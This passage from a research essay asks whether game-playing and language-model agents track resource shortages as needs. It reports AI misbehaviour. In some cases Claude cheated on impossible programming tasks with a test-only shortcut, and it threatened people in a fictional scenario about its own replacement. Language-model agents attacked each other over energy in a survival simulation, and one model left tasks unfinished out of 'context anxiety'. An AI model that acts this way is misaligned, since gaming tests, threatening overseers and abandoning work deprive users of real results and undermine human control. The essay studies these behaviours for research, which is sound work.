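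This makes it unlikely that a variable for missing wood would persist for long without an outside cue. The network could still compute such a variable afresh on every frame, and it could affect several behaviours at once. An experimenter could check by erasing the logs from the image for ten seconds while VPT still had them. If VPT went back to the trees, it was probably relying on the image.

Jucys and colleagues ran a similar test with real logs. VPT normally begins by chopping four logs, so they gave it enough at the start to make a crafting table. On the first try it opened the inventory, picked up the logs, dropped them and went to look for trees. They didn't see this again for more than 500 episodes, and in most of the others VPT used the logs and moved on to the next stage. So without any retraining, it usually didn't gather more wood when it already had enough. This is weak evidence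 of transfer, however, because its training data may have included many people who began crafting with logs in hand.

Jucys and colleagues also placed a villager in brown clothes under leaves and logs, using invisible blocks to keep it still. In roughly 30 per cent of episodes VPT punched the villager to death, which takes about 20 punches. They conclude that VPT mistook the villager for a tree trunk. This is a mistake about what counts as wood, so we can learn little from it about whether VPT was short of wood or responding to the shortage. It would be more informative to give VPT plenty of logs beforehand. If it then attacked the villager less often, its supply of wood would be affecting how it treated things that look like trees.

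The researchers are right to call their behavioural experiments anecdotes, because VPT samples its actions from the probabilities the network computes and so can behave differently in identical situations. When they gave it an iron pickaxe and a choice between a tree and diamond ore worth 20 times as much reward, it chose the tree once and the ore once.

### Adjusting at once or learning again

The experiments with keys, shields and logs resemble revaluation tests like the one with the salt-deprived rats. In a common version, the experimenter feeds rats until they no longer want the food that a lever delivers, then checks whether they still press the lever. An equivalent test for a trained network has to change the network's inputs. If an experimenter makes apples worthless by editing the reward program and keeps the weights fixed, most agents cannot respond, because they don't receive the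 reward as an input.

Shah and colleagues describe an agent that did receive its past reward as an input. It had to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed with each episode, earning reward for the correct next sphere and losing it for a wrong one. In training, a partner that knew the order was sometimes present, and the agent learned to follow it. The researchers then introduced a partner that always went the wrong way. Although its inputs showed the losses as they occurred, the agent kept following this partner, presumably because it had never met a misleading one in training. It did far worse than an agent moving at random.

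Another of their agents adjusted only by learning again. It earned a point for each tree it chopped on a grid that started with 10 trees, and it kept learning while it acted, with no restarts. New trees appeared with a probability that depended on the number remaining, n:

probability of a new tree = 0.3 × log(1 + n) / log(11), but never less than 0.000001

The chance of a new tree growing is about 0.29 per step when nine trees are left and one in a million when none are. As the agent got better at chopping, it usually cut down all the trees and then earned almost no reward for a long time. Further training eventually taught it to leave the trees mostly alone when six or fewer remained. Its behaviour then depended on the supply of trees, but in the opposite direction to hunger, because it held back when trees were scarce. An agent can therefore become sensitive to a resource level without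 having anything like a need for the resource.

Among these agents, the ones that adjusted well had usually had relevant experience in training. Even an immediate adjustment does not show how the agent made it. The agent may plan, working out what pressing a lever leads to and how good that is now. *Predictive representations* discusses an alternative, called the successor representation, which stores how often the agent expects to reach each situation after an action:

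value of an action = sum over situations of (expected visits × present reward there)

Suppose a successor representation stores an expected 0.9 visits to food after a lever press. If the food is worth 10, pressing the lever is worth 9. When the animal is full and the food is worth 0, the lever's value drops to 0 immediately, without any planning. *Predictive representations* (2024) points out that both planning and the successor representation can therefore explain the classic results. They differ if the experimenter disconnects the lever from the food. An agent that plans can take this into account as soon as it learns of the change, but the stored 0.9 is out of date. This difference matters less for a need state, because a change in hunger can alter the value of every action that leads to food under either method.

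An agent that fails a revaluation test may still have the need being tested. *Navigation through the complex world* (2023) reports that extensively trained animals often continue an action after its reward has lost its value. These animals still get hungry, but hunger no longer controls that action. Koch and colleagues trained their agents for 200 million steps, so picking up keys could be a habit, while a shortage of keys still influences something else, such as which route the agent takes.

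Designers can also build in this flexibility. *Habits and goals in synergy* (2023) describes a deep-learning model with a habitual mode and a goal-directed mode, which receives the goal as an extra input. Such a model could change its behaviour as soon as that input changes, but only because the new goal came from outside the network. For a need state, the change would have to come from the agent's own condition.

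### What behaviour alone cannot decide

Suppose an agent in the shield game passes every test in the table. It stops collecting shields when it has enough, keeps further away from monsters when it has too few, and takes more risks for apples when it is well protected. A network could control all three behaviours with one internal variable for the shortage of shields, or with three separate calculations that each compare monsters with shields and control one behaviour. If the calculations give the same results, the two networks behave identically in every situation, so no behavioural experiment can distinguish them. Researchers could distinguish them by intervening inside the network, because changing the single variable would shift all three behaviours, while changing one of the separate calculations would shift only one.

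Conversely, an agent that keeps collecting could have an accurate record of its surplus that does not affect its choice of action. Koch and colleagues found a similar mismatch between actions and value estimates in CoinRun, a game in which the agent runs right past obstacles to reach a coin at the end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent mostly ignored it and ran to the end. The value estimate was also highest near the end wall, whether or not a coin was visible. But when the researchers made the wall passable, the agent ran past the point of highest value and through the wall in all 114 episodes in which it got that far. Its behaviour was therefore a poor guide to its value estimate, and it might be a similar mistake to infer from a key collector's continued collecting that it has no record of its surplus.

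Research on habits in people and machines faces the same problem. *Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-like Agents* (2026) notes that a goal, a habit or both can produce the same action. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (2026) proposes training an AI agent through the consequences of its actions, then making an outcome worthless, either by setting its reward to zero in a separate phase or by telling the agent that the outcome no longer has value. The paper warns that an agent can solve such simple tasks in many ways, so its behaviour does little to narrow down the possible explanations. It therefore relies on additional interventions to decide between them. Telling the agent works only if it understands language, which none of the game-playing networks described so far does.

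## Scarcity and emotion representations in language-model agents

Agents built on language models understand instructions and have scarce resources. A language model is a network trained to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. An agent built on one might write a program, run it, read the errors and try again. All this text has to fit into the context window, the limited number of tokens the model can take in at once, and the agent may also have a budget of tokens, time or money. Researchers have looked for representations of emotions in these models far more than for representations of budgets, but one study of emotions includes a shrinking budget.

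### A desperation vector in Claude

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026), researchers at the AI company Anthropic examined Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of its models from 2025. They chose 171 emotion words and had the model write 12 stories for each emotion on each of 100 topics, without naming the emotion. They then ran the stories through the model and averaged its activations from the 50th token of each story onwards. The vector for desperation is a difference of averages:

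v(desperate) = average for desperate stories − average across all 171 emotions

The texts for every emotion covered the same topics, so the vector should contain little about any one topic. The researchers also removed the main patterns of variation found in emotionally neutral text.

They followed this vector while Claude attempted a programming task with an unrealistically strict speed requirement. Its activation started low, rose when the tests failed and rose again with later attempts. It was high when Claude turned to a shortcut that worked only for the kind of list used in the tests. The activation dropped when the shortcut passed, partly returned while Claude checked the result, and dropped again. In a different programming session, the vector became active when Claude noted in its written reasoning that it had used 501,000 tokens and still had work to do. Activation of the "happy"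 vector fell at the same point.

The budget example is a single passage in which the shortage and the words describing it appeared together, so the vector may have responded to those words and not to the number of tokens left. Sofroniew and colleagues ran a better test of another emotion by changing only the dose of a painkiller in a message. In the later layers, the "terrified" vector was more active for a dangerous dose than for a safe one. Changing only the number of tokens left would test desperation in the same way.

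Hollowell's (2026) replication, *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, gives another reason for caution. It extracted the same 171 vectors from Google's Gemma 2 27B. Most of the passages that activated the "desperate" vector most strongly had no relevant emotional content, and activation often peaked on words such as "don't" and "couldn't". Reports of failed tests are full of such words, so if Claude's vector has the same flaw, negation could account for some of its rise during the programming task. An experimenter could check this by measuring the vector's activation on calm text with as many negations.

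Steering gives much stronger evidence. The researchers added or subtracted emotion vectors at 0.05 of the typical size of the layer's activations. The table shows how often Claude took the shortcut on the programming task, and how often it made a threat in a fictional office where it was about to be replaced. (The office scenario used an earlier version of the model, because the final version too often recognised that it was in a test.)

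| Behaviour | Against "desperate" | Unsteered | Towards "desperate" | Towards "calm" | Against "calm" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taking the shortcut | 0% | 30% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Making a threat | 0% | 22% | 72% | 0% | 66% |

Across seven impossible programming tasks, the rate of cheating rose from about 5 per cent to about 70 per cent as the steering strength of the "desperate" vector went from −0.1 to +0.1. The vector therefore passes the test of causal effect, and it works in both directions, unlike the cheese vector in the maze network. A general disturbance probably does not explain this, because adding either the "happy" or the "sad" vector made threats less common. Steering towards desperation also left no clear signs of emotion in the programming transcripts, so the vector does more than make Claude write like a desperate character.

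Some emotion vectors that a probe can use matter less to the model than this. *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (Khan, Ather and colleagues, 2026) used eight emotion directions in a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, to tell positive from negative tweets with 90.7 per cent accuracy. Removing those directions lowered the model's own accuracy on the task by only 1.1 percentage points more than removing matched random directions did.

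The evidence on the desperation vector's breadth is mixed. The vector affects three different behaviours: cheating, threats and how harshly Claude responds to users. A shortcut does remove the failed test, and a threat might prevent the replacement, but harshness relieves no shortage. The vector is also active when a user describes an eviction or a character in an email panics, so it is not specific to Claude's own shortages. It looks more like a general sense of pressure than a need for tokens. A need for tokens should make the agent give shorter answers and take fewer unnecessary steps, which the steering experiments did not measure.

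The vector transfers in one sense, because it came from short stories about people and changed how an agent programs. But Claude had trained on programming tasks and on a vast amount of text in which desperate people cut corners. A transfer test like the salt lever would need a new way to get more tokens, one that the agent had never encountered while short of them.

The evidence is weakest on persistence. Sofroniew and colleagues found that their vectors mostly follow the emotion relevant to the current text. They also trained a probe to detect a speaker's lasting emotion, but on ordinary documents it responded weakly, and the passages it responded to had little emotion in them. Some context does carry over. When a user described a marriage as going either badly or well and then announced a party in identical words, the later layers still differed between the two versions during the announcement.

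The researchers suggest that it may be wrong to expect an emotion to stay active in a language model. The model stores activations for earlier tokens and can retrieve them later through attention, which is a fair reason not to require constant activity. But an agent that works this way is more like the Minecraft agent that checked its inventory than an animal that stays hungry in an empty room, and its desperation might disappear if an experimenter deleted the earlier text.

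### Progress and remaining context

Raaschou-Jensen, Fierro and Søgaard (2025), in *Real-Time Progress Prediction in Reasoning Language Models*, used linear probes to estimate how far a model had got with a problem. They divided the written reasoning of three models into ten equal parts and trained the probes to predict the current part from the activations. The best probe, on Qwen3-4B, was right 35.9 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. On reasoning longer than 16,000 tokens, which the researchers had excluded from the probe's training data, it was right 21.2 per cent of the time.

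The researchers warn that the probe may partly detect a token's position and the usual length of an answer. Progress through the reasoning also doesn't show whether the model is short of tokens. A model that is 90 per cent of the way through has 100 tokens left if its reasoning is 1,000 tokens long and 1,000 left if it is 10,000 tokens long, and it may have enough in both cases. The probes therefore provide at best partial evidence of tracking, and they do not test the other four criteria. *ThinkEdit* (2025) comes closer to showing a causal effect, because it extracts directions that can control how long a model reasons. However, such a direction might control only one behaviour, like the channels that determined a Sokoban agent's next move.

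Developers have described what looks like a response to a real shortage. Cognition's *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025) reports how the model behaved in Devin, the company's programming agent. Near the apparent end of its context window, the model summarised its progress, took shortcuts and sometimes left tasks unfinished, even when it had plenty of room. It also wrote more notes to itself and ran fewer operations in parallel. Cognition calls this "context anxiety". The model consistently underestimated how many tokens it had left, but gave very precise figures.

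Cognition's remedy was close to a revaluation test. The company enabled a one-million-token context window but capped use at 200,000. After using 180,000 tokens, the model therefore appeared to have 820,000 left instead of 20,000. It then behaved normally, although it could use no more context than before. This suggests that its behaviour depends on the apparent shortage and not on the length of the conversation alone. However, Cognition gives no success rates, and switching to the larger window may have changed other aspects of how the model ran.

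This behaviour looks more like a need than any other result from language models. It is fairly broad, and most of the changes would help. Finishing sooner and running fewer operations save tokens, and notes preserve information outside the window. The notes could also make things worse, because the agent sometimes spent more tokens on them than on the problem. It is less clear whether the behaviour eases once there is room again, as a need should. In a post on long-running programming agents, Anthropic explains that summarising the earlier conversation to free up space can leave the anxiety in place, whereas starting a fresh agent with a handover document removes it. The summary may have kept some reminder of the limit, or the model may have continued a pattern from earlier in the conversation.

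None of these developers reports examining activations, so it remains untested whether the network tracks the resource level internally and whether that representation affects behaviour. Sonnet 4.5 is especially suitable for such a test because Sofroniew and colleagues found the desperation vector in it. Researchers could subtract that vector near the context limit and see whether the model still finished tasks early. If it no longer did, the vector would connect an actual shortage to several behaviours that conserve the resource.

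### Language models that can starve

In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) placed language-model agents on a simulated 30 by 30 grid. Each agent used 2 units of energy to move and 1 to stay put, and died when its energy reached zero. The instructions described the world and the possible actions but did not tell the agents to survive. The models included OpenAI's GPT-4o and several others that newer models have since replaced.

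In one experiment, two agents stood next to each other with 20 units of energy each and no food anywhere. GPT-4o attacked the other agent in 83.3 per cent of trials, and two Gemini models did so in half. Claude 3.5 Haiku never attacked and gave energy away in 83.3 per cent of trials. In another experiment, the researchers told agents to fetch treasure. GPT-4o always complied when the path was safe, but in only a third of trials when it led through deadly poison. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro complied every time in both conditions.

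The evidence is entirely behavioural, so it cannot show whether any model contained a variable for its energy or used one. Nor does the behaviour clearly depend on how much energy an agent has. Avoiding poison protects an agent with plenty of energy as much as a starving one, and giving energy away makes a shortage worse. A clearer test would repeat the two-agent scene with 20, 100 and 500 units each and compare the rates of attack. In a larger simulation with plenty of food, GPT-4.1-mini agents did show something like relief, settling down once they had enough, but GPT-4o agents kept exploring.

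When the instructions described the situation as a game, GPT-4o's attack rate fell from 83.3 to 16.7 per cent, although energy was just as scarce. The model may have been continuing the kind of story the instructions suggested, but the published percentages and standard deviations fit six trials per condition, so the fall was from five attacks to one. If the wording made no difference, a gap at least that large would occur about 8 per cent of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro's attack rate did not change.

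### Human text or reinforcement learning

A game-playing network has no descriptions of suffocation to learn from, so if it develops a need for air, the need must come from training on reward. A language model could learn to respond to scarcity in either of two stages of training. Developers first train a base model to predict text written mostly by people, and text about people who are hungry, poor or running out of time would teach it what they tend to do. Developers then post-train the base model, partly with reinforcement learning on tasks. If tasks fail when the model runs out of tokens, this training could teach it to respond to a low token budget, regardless of what people have written about scarcity.

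The best way to separate these explanations is to compare a base model with its own post-trained version. Sofroniew and colleagues did this for emotions by applying their emotion vectors to Claude before and after post-training. Activations in the two versions correlated at 0.83 on neutral prompts and 0.67 on emotionally challenging ones. Post-training increased the activation of "gloomy" and "brooding" and decreased that of "playful" and "spiteful". The researchers conclude that the model largely inherited these representations from human text. However, they assumed that the vectors meant the same thing in both versions and did not extract new ones from the base model.

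Hollowell did extract vectors from a base model, though a different one. In Gemma, the direction along which the emotion vectors varied most had a correlation of 0.72 with human ratings of how pleasant the emotions are, compared with 0.81 in Claude. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) reports correlations of up to 0.76 and 0.83 in two smaller models, so the pattern does not depend on Claude's training. But Hollowell found a correlation of 0.48 even in Gemma's stored representations of single words, before the network had processed any context, so a model can evidently arrange emotion words by pleasantness without any of those emotions motivating it.

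Post-training influences how a model behaves when it fails. In *Gemma Needs Help*, Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026) gave models impossible puzzles and repeatedly rejected their answers. In the longest test, with seven rejections, more than 70 per cent of conversations with a 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model contained strong expressions of distress, compared with less than 1 per cent for models outside Google's Gemma and Gemini families. The researchers then had base and post-trained versions of three models continue the same partly written answers. The base versions were broadly similar, but post-training made distress more common in Gemma and less common in Qwen and OLMo. Further training on 280 pairs of answers cut Gemma's rate of highly frustrated responses from 35 to 0.3 per cent, and measurements of its activations suggested that internal signs of negative emotion fell too.

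Both explanations may be partly right. Hollowell describes work by Han and colleagues, who trained models by reinforcement learning in their own environment and found a direction associated with reward. This direction aligned closely with the pleasant–unpleasant direction among emotion vectors. It was already partly present in models that had only learned to predict text, so reinforcement learning had given an existing representation a new use.

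Post-training is the more plausible source of context anxiety. Cognition had not seen it in any model before Sonnet 4.5, and Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that it was absent from Claude Opus 4.5 under the same conditions. All these models had presumably learned from much the same human writing about scarcity. But they also differ in ways other than post-training, and Anthropic does not say what removed the behaviour.

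None of these studies compares a base model with its post-trained version as a budget shrinks. Such a comparison would have to separate reinforcement learning from the rest of post-training, for example by training two copies of one base model on the same tasks and making only one of them fail when it runs out of tokens. If human text is enough to produce the response, the desperation vector's activation should rise in the base model when the stated budget shrinks and nothing else changes, and steering with the vector should already change how the model uses its tokens. If reinforcement learning creates the response, only the copy that could run out of tokens should develop it. Han and colleagues' result suggests a third possibility, in which the activation rises in all three models but affects token use mainly in that copy.
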